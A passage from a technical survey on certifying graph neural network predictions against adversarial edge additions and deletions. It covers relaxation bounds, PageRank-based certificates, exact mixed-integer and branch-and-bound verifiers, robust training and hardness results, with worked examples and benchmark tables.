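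A chain of two carbon atoms with one hydrogen each shows why. Let the edge between the carbons have weight 1 and each edge to a hydrogen have weight $h$, which grows as the hydrogens move closer to their carbons. Both carbons have total weight $1+h$, so GCN-style normalisation without self-loops gives the edge between them the weight $1/(1+h)$. This is 0.5 for $h=1$ and 0.01 for $h=99$, and it tends to 0 as $h$ grows. In the coarse graph, where each hydrogen has merged with its carbon, each carbon's only neighbour is the other carbon, and the edge between them has weight 1. The merger therefore raises the weight on messages between the carbons from almost 0 to 1.

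This is consistent with the theorems above, because the graphs do not converge in the distances those theorems use. As the hydrogens approach, some edge weights tend to infinity, and so does the operator norm of the change in the adjacency matrix. The theory for cut distance requires bounded weights, and Amran and colleagues require a bound on the total weight at each node, so neither applies. The normalised adjacency matrices do converge, but to a graph in which the carbons are disconnected rather than to the coarse graph.

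Koke and colleagues instead measure convergence through heat flow. With the Laplacian $\mathcal{L} = D - A$, the matrix $e^{-t\mathcal{L}}$ describes how heat placed on the nodes spreads along the edges in time $t$. Heat equalises almost at once between two nodes joined by a very heavy edge, so they behave like one node. Networks that use $e^{-t\mathcal{L}}$, or suitable combinations of such matrices, in place of the adjacency matrix are continuous with respect to this kind of convergence, and their errors in the table hardly depend on the resolution.

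For two graphs on the same nodes, the paper bounds the difference between the network's representations by a constant times an average of $\|e^{-t\mathcal{L}}-e^{-t\mathcal{L}'}\|$ over $t$. This bound has the form that the recipe requires, so the next step is to calculate the norm for an edge edit. The norm is at most 1. At $t=1$, it is $1-e^{-2}\approx 0.86$ when the edit joins two isolated nodes, but only 0.0003 when it adds the last missing edge to a group of ten nodes. A network that is continuous across resolutions is therefore insensitive to extra edges inside tightly connected groups, but one edge between nodes with no other connection can still move its input by almost the maximum distance.

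## Bounding the worst edge change in a trained network

A Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of graphs, and bounds built from it combine worst cases that may never occur together, even when the formula uses the trained weights. *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* (2026) uses only the original graph and the trained network to derive a closed-form bound on how far a given number of edge edits can move a GIN's output. The bound is valid, but one of its factors can grow rapidly with the number of layers and the maximum degree.

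Three methods from 2019 and 2020 instead take one trained network and one graph and try to find the smallest margin that any admissible set of edits can produce. When the exact minimum is too hard to compute, they solve an easier problem, called a relaxation, which gives the attacker every admissible option and some impossible ones. The extra options can't raise the minimum, so the result is a lower bound on the true one.

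### Interval bounds by hand

Suppose a node has four neighbours, and the attacker may delete any of the four edges. The network's single layer sums the neighbours' messages into two totals, $S_1$ and $S_2$. The scores for the two classes are $\text{ReLU}(S_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(S_2)$.

| Neighbour | Adds to $S_1$ | Adds to $S_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −2 |
| d | 1 | 0 |
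| Total | 7 | 1 |

The network predicts class 1 with a margin of $7-1=6$.

Interval bounds compute the lowest possible score for class 1 and the highest possible score for class 2 separately, then subtract. If we ignore the budget, $S_1$ can fall to 0 (all edges deleted) and $S_2$ can rise to 3 (only c deleted). The resulting lower bound on $S_1 - S_2$ is $-3$, which is too weak to certify the prediction against even one deletion.

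Using the budget tightens this bound. With one deletion, $S_1$ is at least 4, reached by removing a, and $S_2$ is at most 3, reached by removing c. The bound is now $4-3=1$, so the prediction is safe. With two deletions, $S_1$ can fall to 2, and the bound drops to $-1$. Lu and colleagues describe a similar case with five uncertain edges and a budget of two. At least three edges must remain, so if all the messages are positive, their sum can't fall below the sum of the three smallest.

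Even the better bound is too low, because it removes a for one class and c for the other, while an attacker with one deletion can remove only one of them. Removing a leaves a margin of 4, and removing c leaves 3, which is the true minimum.

A linear relaxation keeps the two scores tied to the same deletions. With two deletions $S_2$ stays between $-2$ and 3, and on that range ReLU never rises above the straight line $0.6(S_2+2)$ that joins its end points. $S_1$ stays positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The margin is therefore at least

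$$S_1 - 0.6\,(S_2+2),$$

which is 5.2 before any deletion. Deleting a lowers this expression by 1.8, b by 1.4, c by 2.2 and d by 1. The two worst deletions, c and a, leave 1.2, so the relaxation certifies the prediction against two deletions.

| Deletions allowed | True smallest margin | Intervals, budget ignored | Intervals with budget | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
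| 2 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | −2 | −0.2 |

The prediction does not change under any three edge deletions, but the certified radius is only 0, 1 or 2, depending on the method. The linear relaxation cannot certify three deletions because it replaces ReLU with a straight line. Deleting a, b and c brings $S_2$ to 0, where ReLU gives 0 but the line gives 1.2.

The gaps usually widen with depth. In a second layer, the incoming messages are known only to lie within intervals, and a simple bound can allow an edge to be deleted in one layer but kept in the next.

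### Networks that average with PageRank weights

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, gave the first certificate for edge changes in a graph neural network. They chose a model in which the edges matter at only one point. An ordinary neural network computes class scores $H_u$ for each node $u$ from that node's features alone. The final scores of a node $t$ are a weighted average of all the $H_u$, and the weights $\pi_t(u)$ come from personalised PageRank, in which the walker's jumps, made with probability $1-\alpha$, always lead back to $t$. The margin against a class $c$ is

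$$m_c(t) = \sum_u \pi_t(u)\, r_u, \qquad r_u = H_{u,c^*} - H_{u,c}.$$

An edge edit changes only how often the walker visits each node and leaves $r_u$ fixed, so the attacker tries to steer the walker towards nodes with low $r_u$. Label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels along the edges, has the same form, and the same certificate applies to it.

The threat model again consists of fragile edges and budgets, but the edges are directed, and the local budget $b_v$ limits changes to edges that leave node $v$. Each edit to an undirected graph changes two directed edges, so the guarantee remains valid if the budgets allow for both. However, it also covers one-way changes, which are impossible in an undirected graph.

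With local budgets only, Bojchevski and Günnemann compute the exact minimum by policy iteration. Let $x_v$ be the total of the values $r_u$ that a walker starting at $v$ is expected to collect before the next jump. It equals $r_v$ plus $\alpha$ times the mean of $x$ over the nodes that $v$ points to, and the margin is $(1-\alpha)\,x_t$. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Solve the linear equations for $x$ on the current graph.
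2. At each node, compare the candidates with the current mean of $x$ over the nodes it points to. Deleting an edge to a node above the mean helps the attacker, and so does adding an edge to a node below it.
3. Go back to the original edges and, at each node, apply the edits with the largest differences, up to the local budget. Stop when the selection no longer changes.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and a node $t$ with $r_t = 1$ has edges to $a$ ($r_a = 2$) and $b$ ($r_b = -1$). The attacker may delete one of these edges or add an edge from $t$ to $c$ ($r_c = -3$). Nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$ each have a single edge, back to $t$, which the attacker can't change. Before the attack, the margin is 0.83.

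In the first round the mean is 1.33. Node a lies 1.5 above the mean and c lies 3.5 below it, so the algorithm adds the edge to c, which lowers the margin to 0.44. On this new graph the mean is $-0.22$. Node a is 2.67 above it and c is 2.33 below, so the algorithm undoes the addition and deletes the edge to a. The margin falls to 0.33, and the third round changes nothing. The prediction is therefore safe against any single change. An attacker allowed two changes can add the edge to c and delete the edge to a, which reduces the margin to 0.

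The result is exact because lowering $x$ at one node never raises it at another, so every node can use its full budget. The best edits also don't depend on the target $t$, so one run for each pair of classes covers every node in the graph. Cora-ML has seven classes and therefore needs at most 49 runs.

A global budget makes the nodes compete for edits, and the problem becomes NP-hard. It includes the problem of choosing $k$ new links that raise a web page's PageRank the most. Bojchevski and Günnemann write the task as a linear programme with additional quadratic constraints that count the edits, then replace those constraints with a single linear one. In the relaxed version an edit at node $i$ costs

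$$\frac{\text{how often the walk visits } i}{\text{an upper bound on how often it could}}$$

instead of 1. If the walk visits a node half as often as the bound permits, an edit there costs half a unit, and the imaginary attacker can afford more edits than the real one. To get good upper bounds, the method runs policy iteration once per node, each time maximising the visits to that node. If the resulting bound on the margin is negative, it is still worth applying the edits that the relaxed problem selected, since they may turn out to be a real attack.

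In the experiments, the exact algorithm finished within a few rounds and a few seconds on 10,000 fragile edges. The running time of the relaxed version grew linearly with the number of edges. Far more nodes were robust when the attacker could only delete edges. Lowering $\alpha$, which makes the walker return to $t$ more often, increased robustness considerably and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%.

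The shares of robust nodes in these experiments depend partly on the limits placed on the attacker. Each node's local budget was $\max(d - 11 + s, 0)$, where $d$ is the node's degree and $s$ is the attack strength. At $s=6$ a node with five or fewer edges therefore has a budget of zero, and this version of Cora-ML has fewer than three edges per node on average. The attacker also couldn't delete the edges of a spanning tree, a minimal set of edges that keeps the graph connected. Citeseer has 4,715 edges, and a tree connecting all of its 3,312 nodes would need 3,311.

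### Deletions in a graph convolutional network

A GCN uses the edges in every layer, so its margin isn't linear in a simple quantity such as a PageRank vector. Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, certify its node predictions against edge deletions, with at most $q$ at each node and $Q$ in total. They justify the restriction to deletions by assuming that an attacker has already inserted some edges. Deleting those edges would recover the unknown clean graph, so if no deletions within the budget change the prediction, the clean graph must have the same prediction.

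Optimising over the edges is difficult because the GCN's edge weight $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$ depends on them nonlinearly. Zügner and Günnemann therefore optimise over the weights directly. Suppose two adjacent nodes have four neighbours each, and each node can lose at most $q=1$ edge. The weight between them starts at 0.2. It becomes 0 if the edge between them is deleted, 0.22 if one of them loses a different edge, and 0.25 if both do. The relaxation allows every value from 0 to 0.25, subject to further constraints on each row of the weight matrix and on the matrix as a whole.

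The second layer adds another difficulty because it multiplies these weights by hidden vectors that depend on the same weights. The problem therefore contains products of two unknowns, which makes it a bilinear programme. A standard linear relaxation replaces each product $xz$ with a new variable constrained by linear inequalities. If $x$ and $z$ both range from 0 to 1, then at $x=z=0.5$ the true product is 0.25, but the inequalities allow the new variable to take any value from 0 to 0.5.

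Branch-and-bound reduces this slack by dividing the range of one variable in two, solving a linear programme on each part, and keeping the lower of the two bounds. In the example, restricting $x$ to the range from 0 to 0.5 halves the largest gap. Finding the exact optimum could take infinitely many splits, but certification requires only the sign of the optimum, so the search can stop as soon as the lower bound rises above zero. It also stops when the upper bound falls below zero, but the result is then "unknown" because the matrix that produced the negative margin may not belong to any graph.

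On Cora-ML, about 80% of the searches ended within 50 iterations. Zügner and Günnemann (2020) report that the method certified up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation. The improvement comes entirely from the bound, since the networks and the permitted edits were the same.

Some predictions are fragile, so even a better bound would not certify them. Zügner and Günnemann report that a single edit can change the predicted class of up to 11% of nodes.

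### Additions and deletions in graph classification

In *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (2020), Jin, Shi and colleagues certify the label of a whole graph. Their network has one hidden layer that averages over each node and its neighbours, followed by a readout that averages over nodes. The attacker may add and delete undirected edges, within a budget for each node and a budget for the whole graph.

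With this architecture the margin is a sum of one term per node, and each term depends only on that node's own row of the adjacency matrix. If an attacker could change the rows independently, dynamic programming would find the exact minimum. It computes the lowest value each node's term can reach with zero, one, two or more changes, then divides the global budget among the nodes to minimize the sum. Suppose one node's lowest values are 3, 1 and 0.5 with zero, one and two changes, and another's are 2, 1.2 and 0. With two changes in total, the margin is lowest when each node gets one, which gives $1+1.2=2.2$. Making both changes at the first node gives $0.5+2=2.5$, and making both at the second gives $3+0=3$.

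In an undirected graph the rows aren't independent, because deleting an edge changes the rows of both endpoints. If deleting the edge between $u$ and $v$ lowers the term of $u$ by 2 and raises the term of $v$ by 1.5, the total changes by $-0.5$. An attacker who could delete the edge in $u$'s row alone would change it by $-2$.

Lagrange duality reduces this error by putting a price $p$ on mismatches. Deleting the edge only in $u$'s row costs the attacker $p$, and deleting it only in $v$'s row earns $p$. A real deletion does both, so the two payments cancel and the bound is valid at any price. The lowest total is then

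$$\min(0,\,-2+p) + \min(0,\,1.5-p).$$

Without a multiplier, this is $-2$. With any multiplier from 1.5 to 2, it is $-0.5$, which is the true effect. With many edges and shared budgets, even the best multipliers can leave a gap between the bound and the true effect.

ReLU makes the terms for single nodes slow to compute, since the method would have to try every combination of changed neighbours. Jin and colleagues avoid this with a convex envelope. They let each edge take any value between 0 and 1, and replace the function to be minimised with the highest convex function that never exceeds it. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so standard methods can find the minimum. For ReLU itself, they use a straight line and interval bounds with a local budget, as in the worked example.

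The main tests used Enzymes, a set of 600 graphs in six classes, with a median of 32 nodes per graph. Jin and colleagues also ran an attack on every graph to see how many were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Almost none were in this group with a linear activation in place of ReLU, and fewer than 20% were with ReLU. Computing the certificate took 0.37 seconds per graph and class with the linear activation and 1 second with ReLU. On a set with a median of 284 nodes, it took 7.3 and 28 seconds, respectively.

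These certificates are tight, but the classifiers they apply to were weak. With average pooling, the networks classified only 29% to 32% of the Enzymes test graphs correctly, compared with about 17% for guessing. A high share of certified graphs therefore does not mean that a high share were both certified and correctly classified.

The local budgets were also strict. A node's budget was its degree minus the largest degree in the graph, plus a strength $s$. If the largest degree is 6 and $s=2$, two edges can change at a node with six neighbours, one at a node with five, and none at any other node. An undirected edit needs budget at both ends, so an attacker with a global budget of 20 may be unable to use all of it. Jin and colleagues note that the certified share doesn't fall to zero even for large global budgets. They attribute this to the node features, which the attack leaves unchanged.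 The local limits probably also contribute.

### Robust training

Standard networks often have few certifiable predictions, either because the predictions are fragile or because the bounds are loose for those weights. Robust training addresses both problems by making the certificate part of the training objective. For each training node and each rival class $c$, it adds a penalty

$$\max(0,\ M - \underline{m}_c),$$

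where $\underline{m}_c$ is the certified lower bound on the margin and $M$ is a target. The penalty disappears once the bound reaches $M$.

Training requires the gradient of this penalty, which depends on a bound that is itself the result of an optimisation. This gradient is easy to compute in the PageRank model. Each training step finds the worst graph for the current weights, holds it fixed, and differentiates the margin on that graph. Another option is to use the dual problem, which turns the minimisation over edits into a maximisation. Any feasible point of the dual gives a valid lower bound, so training can use a rough solution. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the dual approach for attacks on node features.

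Bojchevski and Günnemann trained the PageRank model against deletions at strength $s=10$. The share of certified nodes rose by about 13% at that strength and by less at others. On Citeseer, the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, was 0.70 with standard training and 0.73 with the penalty above. A variant that applies the usual training loss to the worst-case margins certified more nodes than the penalty did, but its F1 score was slightly lower, at 0.72.

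Jin and colleagues also report more certified graphs and no loss of accuracy. But they chose the penalty weight and the training strength partly because these settings didn't hurt accuracy, so their result shows that such settings exist, not that networks can generally be made robust without losing accuracy. A heavy penalty can push a network towards ignoring edges, since the bound is as high as the ordinary margin when the network ignores them.

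Adversarial training is an alternative that requires less computation. It trains on attacked graphs without computing a bound. In the 2020 experiments by Zügner and Günnemann, it didn't increase the share of nodes certified against deletions. Only their 2019 robust training method increased that share consistently, even though it was designed for feature attacks. Günnemann suggests that edge changes may have a special property that makes adversarial training less effective, or that the attacks used in training were too far from the worst case. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) identified theoretical and practical limitations in the earlier work on adversarial training and report overcoming them.

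### What later methods improved

The results from 2019 and 2020 apply to particular small architectures. All three methods need a new derivation when the architecture changes, and they assume the weights stay fixed when the edges change. Later work has removed several of the other restrictions.

*Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024) handles uncertain edges and features together, over several message-passing steps and with any element-wise activation function. It describes the reachable node vectors by polynomials in shared variables, one for each uncertain edge. Each variable appears wherever its edge has an effect, so the method preserves the dependence between the two scores that interval bounds lose in the worked example. The running time is polynomial in the number of uncertain edges and features, whereas the number of possible graphs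 grows exponentially.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the PageRank certificate to threat models that weight adding an edge differently from deleting one. This suits social platforms, for example, where creating a fake link may be much easier than removing a link between two other users.

Interval bounds have also improved. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) uses the graph's structure and the budgets to narrow the range of each variable, which let the solver run faster and solve more cases. The solver can keep searching when the bound alone is inconclusive. Lu and colleagues use budget-aware bounds in the same way.

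## Exact search for the smallest harmful edge change

The bounds in the previous section can leave a prediction undecided even when no harmful edit exists. Given enough time, an exact method either proves that no admissible set of edits changes the prediction or finds a set that does. Repeating the search with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on finds the smallest harmful change, and therefore the exact robustness radius. In the worst case, however, the running time doubles with every further edge that the attacker may change.

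### A network with undecided edges as a mixed-integer programme

A mixed-integer programme minimises a linear expression under linear inequalities, where some unknowns must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers include the open-source SCIP and the commercial Gurobi. To use one, we have to write the edges, the network and the budget as linear inequalities.

Each fragile edge gets an unknown $A_{uv}$, which is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent. A layer that sums over neighbours then adds up the products $A_{uv} h_u$. From the second layer on, $h_u$ itself depends on the edges, so these are products of two unknowns. If a number $h$ is known to lie between $l$ and $u$, a new unknown $p$ can replace the product $Ah$:

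$$lA \le p \le uA, \qquad h-u(1-A) \le p \le h-l(1-A).$$

For $A=0$ the first pair forces $p=0$, and for $A=1$ the second pair forces $p=h$. Replacing products is exact here because $A$ is always 0 or 1, whereas for the GCN it was only a relaxation.

ReLU works similarly. If its input $s$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the output $z$ gets a switch $q$ that is 0 or 1:

$$z\ge 0,\quad z\ge s,\quad z\le s-l(1-q),\quad z\le uq.$$

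With $q=1$ these give $z=s$, and with $q=0$ they give $z=0$. The budget is linear too. A fragile edge in the original graph contributes $1-A_{uv}$ to the number of edits, and one not in the original graph contributes $A_{uv}$. These contributions may sum to at most $\Delta$ over all fragile edges and at most $\delta$ at each node.

The solver then minimises the margin by branch-and-bound. It splits the problem by fixing an unknown to 0 or 1, so the search ends after finitely many splits. The four-neighbour example from the previous section shows what a split achieves. The neighbours added 3, 2, 1 and 1 to $S_1$ and 2, 1, −2 and 0 to $S_2$, and the linear relaxation gave a bound of −0.2 for three deletions. Now split on the ReLU switch for class 2:

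- **Switch at 0.** The score for class 2 is 0, so the margin is $S_1$, which is at least 1 after three deletions.
- **Switch at 1.** The margin is $S_1-S_2$, to which the neighbours contribute 1, 1, 3 and 1. Deleting the 3 and two of the others leaves 1.

Both halves give a margin of at least 1, so one split proves what the relaxation couldn't.

### Tighter ranges and what they save

The encoding needs valid values of $l$ and $u$ before the search starts. Wide ranges slow the search but still give the correct answer. The slowdown occurs because the solver gets its intermediate bounds by temporarily letting the 0–1 unknowns take fractional values, and wide ranges then allow $p$ and $z$ to differ more from their true values.

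*Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* presents a tool, SCIP-MPNN, that computes narrower ranges in two ways. The first uses the budget before the search starts. The second recomputes the ranges during the search, after the solver has fixed some edges and spent part of the budget. In the paper's small example, a node may undergo three changes. Its next value lies between −9 and 9 if the budget is ignored and between −4 and 9 if it is used. Once the solver has fixed four edges, the range shrinks to between −1 and 4.

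The main tests used three-layer networks with 16 hidden values per node on two sets of molecular graphs, ENZYMES and MUTAG (188 graphs in two classes). The attacker could add and delete edges up to a global budget of 1% to 10% of the edge count. The local budgets followed the rule of Jin and colleagues, which allows edge changes only at nodes whose degree is close to the largest in the graph. Each search had a two-hour time limit.

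At strength $s=2$ on ENZYMES, SCIP solved 94% of the problems with the plain ranges and 99% with the budget-aware ones, and the average time fell from 606 to 231 seconds. At $s=4$, which opens more nodes to attack, SCIP solved 51% with the plain ranges and 68% with the budget-aware ones, while Gurobi solved 90% with the budget-aware ones.

Recomputing the ranges during the search made little difference overall. An even slower method, which solves an optimisation problem for each range, took 6,045 seconds per graph on 44 robust MUTAG cases and shortened the search that followed from 336 to 332 seconds.

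For node classification on Cora and CiteSeer, SCIP-MPNN solved every problem, in under half a second on average. These problems were easier because the networks had two layers and the attacker could only delete edges, so only the part of the graph within two steps of the target mattered. A GCN would need three steps because its weights depend on node degrees. If the attacker could add edges, any of about 3,000 nodes could become a neighbour, and the paper describes that problem as too large to optimise over.

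SCIP-MPNN also compares the predicted class with one fixed rival, the next class in numerical order. Cora has seven classes, so a complete guarantee takes six runs, one per rival class. Lu and colleagues later tested Cora nodes with up to ten edge deletions. Of the nodes whose robustness they could determine, 79% were robust against the one fixed rival, but only 54% were robust against all six.

The guarantee of an exact search also assumes exact arithmetic. During the SCIP-MPNN experiments, Gurobi reported that several problems had no solution although SCIP had found one. Gurobi's developers have since fixed the bug, but the workaround used in the experiments made Gurobi return solutions that violated the constraints. The published results leave out every case in which the solvers disagreed, which at $s=2$ removed 85 of 6,000 cases on ENZYMES and 291 of 1,880 on MUTAG. Anyone can check a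 reported attack by running the network on the changed graph, but there is no such quick check for a result of "robust", so it is worth confirming with a second solver if much depends on it.

### Adding one layer at a time

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* presents GNNev, which uses nearly the same encoding with Gurobi but adds the network's layers one at a time, starting with the last. At first, the vectors entering the last layer can take any values within their ranges. If no attack exists even with this extra freedom, the prediction is robust and the search stops. Otherwise, GNNev adds the constraints of the layer below and solves again, reusing the solver's earlier results. An attack counts as real only if it satisfies the constraints of all layers.

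Encoding one layer at a time helps in node classification because each further layer brings in many more nodes. The layer-by-layer version was faster than a version that encodes everything at once on up to 82% of the robust cases, although the average time on Cora with sum aggregation fell only from 9.2 to 7.8 seconds.

GNNev also supports mean and maximum aggregation and checks all rival classes. For the mean, it adds a variable for the node's degree and requires that degree times mean equals the sum of the messages. Accounting for the edit budget also tightens the bounds on the mean. In one example, a node has one fixed neighbour, two that the attacker could remove and two that the attacker could add, with one edit allowed. Using the budget raises the lower bound from −1.67 to 0.5.

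The comparison with SCIP-MPNN used three-layer sum networks, deletions only, one rival class and a limit of 300 seconds. SCIP-MPNN ran with Gurobi in two versions, of which the faster counted. On Cora, GNNev answered all 2,708 questions at every budget from 1 to 50, in 5 to 8 seconds on average. SCIP-MPNN missed at most two and took about 14 seconds. ENZYMES was harder:

| Deletions allowed | Answered by GNNev (of 600) | Found robust by GNNev | Answered by SCIP-MPNN (of 600) |
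|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 582 | 572 |
| 2 | 495 | 399 | 491 |
| 5 | 152 | 43 | 35 |
| 10 | 210 | 9 | 20 |
| 50 | 544 | 2 | 20 |

Intermediate budgets are the hardest for GNNev. With 50 deletions, nearly every graph has an attack that is easy to find. A high share of answered questions can therefore mean that the model is fragile.

In a separate test that included edge additions, GNNev answered every question on Cora and on two fraud-detection graphs from Amazon and Yelp. But the set of fragile edges contained only one randomly chosen absent edge per node. The Amazon graph has 11,944 nodes, so a fraudster who can link to any account has thousands of options that this test did not cover. The verdicts are exact but apply only to the chosen set.

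GNNev can vary node features along with the edges. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks when numbers attached to the edges vary, such as the conductance of a power line. The edges themselves stay fixed, so its guarantees don't cover adding or removing edges.

### Searching partly decided graphs

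Lu and colleagues do without a general-purpose solver. Their tool, Roblight, works on partly decided graphs, in which each fragile edge is present, absent or undecided. It starts with all fragile edges undecided and applies two quick tests:

1. The non-robustness tester returns every undecided edge to its original state and runs the network. If the class has changed, the search has found an attack.
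2. The bound propagator computes an interval for every node value, layer by layer, that holds however the undecided edges turn out. If the lowest score of the predicted class is at least the highest score of every rival, no attack exists on this branch. (The paper prints this inequality with the two classes swapped.)

If neither test is conclusive, Roblight picks an undecided edge. It first tries editing the edge, which uses one unit of the budget, and then tries leaving it unchanged, which uses none. When no edits are left, the first test alone determines the result.

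In the sign-of-sum example from the first section, call the four $+1$ neighbours a, b, c and d, and the $-1$ neighbour e. Suppose that a tie keeps the class "plus", that the attacker may delete up to three edges, and that the bound propagator does not account for this budget.

| Step | Decided so far | Edits left | Sum with the rest unchanged | Lowest possible sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
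| 1 | nothing | 3 | 3 | −1 | unknown |
| 2 | a deleted | 2 | 2 | −1 | unknown |
| 3 | a, b deleted | 1 | 1 | −1 | unknown |
| 4 | a, b, c deleted | 0 | 0 | −1 | no attack (budget spent) |
| 5 | a, b deleted, c kept | 1 | 1 | 0 | no attack |
| 6 | a deleted, b kept | 2 | 2 | 0 | no attack |
| 7 | a kept | 3 | 3 | 0 | no attack |

The search proves the prediction robust in seven steps, whereas checking every combination of deleted and kept edges would cover 32 graphs for the five edges. Steps 5 to 7 are short because keeping one positive neighbour is enough to balance e. With a budget of four, the search deletes a, b, c and d in turn, reaches a sum of −1 at the fifth step and returns the four deletions as an attack. The radius is therefore 3, which matches the calculation by hand.

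A bound that uses the budget settles the first case immediately, since three edits lower the sum by at most 3. Such a bound is essential when the attacker can also add edges. If 100 absent edges to nodes with value $-1$ are fragile, the bound that ignores the budget starts at $-101$, and keeping $a$ no longer proves anything, but the bound that uses the budget is still 0.

In the tests by Lu and colleagues, however, leaving out the budget-aware bounds hardly changed the running time. Those tests allowed ten deletions on graphs where a node has about two incoming edges on average, so at most nodes the budget ruled out very little. Other optimisations helped more. Roblight starts with the edges closest to the target and recomputes only the values that a decision affects. It also multiplies messages by the weights before adding them, which keeps the entries of a node's vector tied to the same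 choice of edges. Together these optimisations cut the average time from 5.1 seconds to 0.002 on the Cora cases that every version could solve.

### Measured performance and exact radii

Lu and colleagues compared all three tools on four-layer networks with sum aggregation and one rival class. They also ran Roblight and SCIP-MPNN on the graph classification data sets, where the attacker could add and delete edges. The table combines results for budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions on the first three data sets and 1, 2 and 5 edits on the last two. The time limits were 300 and 600 seconds.

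| Data set | Questions | Roblight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 99.8%, 0.4 s | 69%, 27 s | 82%, 54 s |
| CiteSeer | 13,248 | 99.8%, 0.1 s | 92%, 15 s | 98%, 13 s |
| Wisconsin | 1,004 | 99%, 1.2 s | 76%, 18 s | 84%, 39 s |
| MUTAG | 1,128 | 100%, 0.1 s | not run | 42%, 129 s |
| ENZYMES | 3,600 | 94%, 16 s | not run | 19%, 114 s |

The average times cover only the questions each tool solved, so tools that left the hard ones unsolved look faster than they are. GNNev and SCIP-MPNN have swapped ranks since the three-layer comparison, but SCIP-MPNN also ran with SCIP this time instead of Gurobi. Roblight's lead is too large for these details to explain, and the GNNev paper acknowledges it. The paper also notes as an advantage that mixed-integer methods, unlike Roblight, can produce a record of the proof for a separate program to check.

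Roblight can also compute the radius directly. If neither test settles a branch, the code finds the radius with the chosen edge unchanged, $r_1$, and with the edge edited, $r_2$, and returns the smaller of $r_1$ and $r_2+1$. Lu and colleagues ran this for every node with a limit of 600 seconds. The next table gives the number of nodes with each radius for four-layer sum networks under deletions, against all rival classes.

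| Data set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more | No harmful set | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 580 | 349 | 172 | 94 | 49 | 1,447 | 17 |
| CiteSeer | 521 | 206 | 87 | 40 | 44 | 2,388 | 26 |
| Texas | 77 | 31 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 61 | 0 |

For 21% of the nodes on Cora and 42% on Texas, a small network of web pages, deleting one edge can change the predicted class. More than half of the nodes on Cora keep their predicted class whichever edges are deleted, but that column includes every node with no incoming edges to delete. Allowing additions too could only lower these radii.

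Larger radii take longer to establish. On CiteSeer, establishing a radius of 0 took 0.01 seconds on average and a radius of 10 took 151 seconds.

The molecules in MUTAG often had little robustness to certify. When edges could be either added or deleted, 53 of the 188 molecules kept their predicted class under any one edit, and only two kept it under any two. For the other 186, no valid certificate could cover two edits, however tight its bounds. If a relaxed bound returns "unknown" on such a graph, the network's lack of robustness is a more likely cause than a loose bound. Some of the harmful edits produce impossible molecules, so a threat model that excluded them might give larger radii.

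Exact search remains limited to small networks. In 2025 Lu and colleagues knew of no reported exact results from any tool beyond four layers and 32 hidden values per node. One reason is that the ranges of possible node values widen quickly with depth. In GNNev's three-layer sum networks on Cora, with one edge deletion allowed, the average range width was 0.6 after the first layer, 7.5 after the second and 92 after the third.

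### What the hardness results mean for one graph and one budget

Deciding whether a harmful set of edits exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether none exists is coNP-complete. An attack is quick to check once found, but no one knows a form of proof for robustness that is always short.

The proof by Lu and colleagues uses a star-shaped graph much like the sign-of-sum example. A node $v$ has one neighbour with a negative value, and its other neighbours have positive whole numbers as values. A fixed two-layer network gives class 1 a score of ½ and class 2 the absolute value of the neighbours' sum. With the values 3, 5, 6, 7 and −12, the sum is 9, so the network predicts class 2. The attacker may delete all but one of the edges, but can change the prediction only by making the sum 0. The positive values that remain must therefore add up to 12, as 5 and 7 do after 3 and 6 are deleted. Choosing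 numbers that add up to a given target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

In the sign-of-sum example, by contrast, deleting a $+1$ neighbour lowers the sum by 1 whatever else the attacker does, so picking the best edits one at a time is optimal. A trained network can resemble either situation, depending on the node, and the theorem doesn't predict the running time for any particular case.

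The search is hard because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of edits allowed. With 30 fragile edges, there are 466 sets of at most two edits, which a computer can try one by one, but about 53 million sets of at most ten. Pruning greatly shortens the search. At the average rate that Lu and colleagues measured on Cora, Roblight would need about 500 steps for 30 fragile edges, while a full search could take two billion. Even with a small budget, the problem can be large if the attacker may edit any pair of nodes in a large graph. Restricting the fragile edges to those an attacker could really change makes the search faster and more realistic.

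Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm, however long it runs, can always decide whether a graph classifier with sum aggregation satisfies a given property on graphs of every size. One such property is that the classifier never assigns a certain label to any graph of a given kind. The proof builds networks that recognise whether a graph encodes a solution to a word puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. Solutions can be arbitrarily long, and no algorithm can always tell whether one exists.

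For node classifiers, the question becomes decidable if node degrees stay below a fixed bound, because only finitely many neighbourhood shapes can then influence a node. For each shape, the question reduces to one about an ordinary neural network.

Neither result rules out exact search for one graph and a fixed budget of edge changes. The number of admissible graphs is then finite, so the search can always find an answer given enough time. Sälzer and Lange point out that earlier work on edge changes falls within this finite case. Their impossibility result concerns a single proof that covers every graph the model might receive. A Lipschitz bound can still provide such a proof for particular networks, because the theorem rules out only a method that decides every case.

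## Certificates from random edge noise

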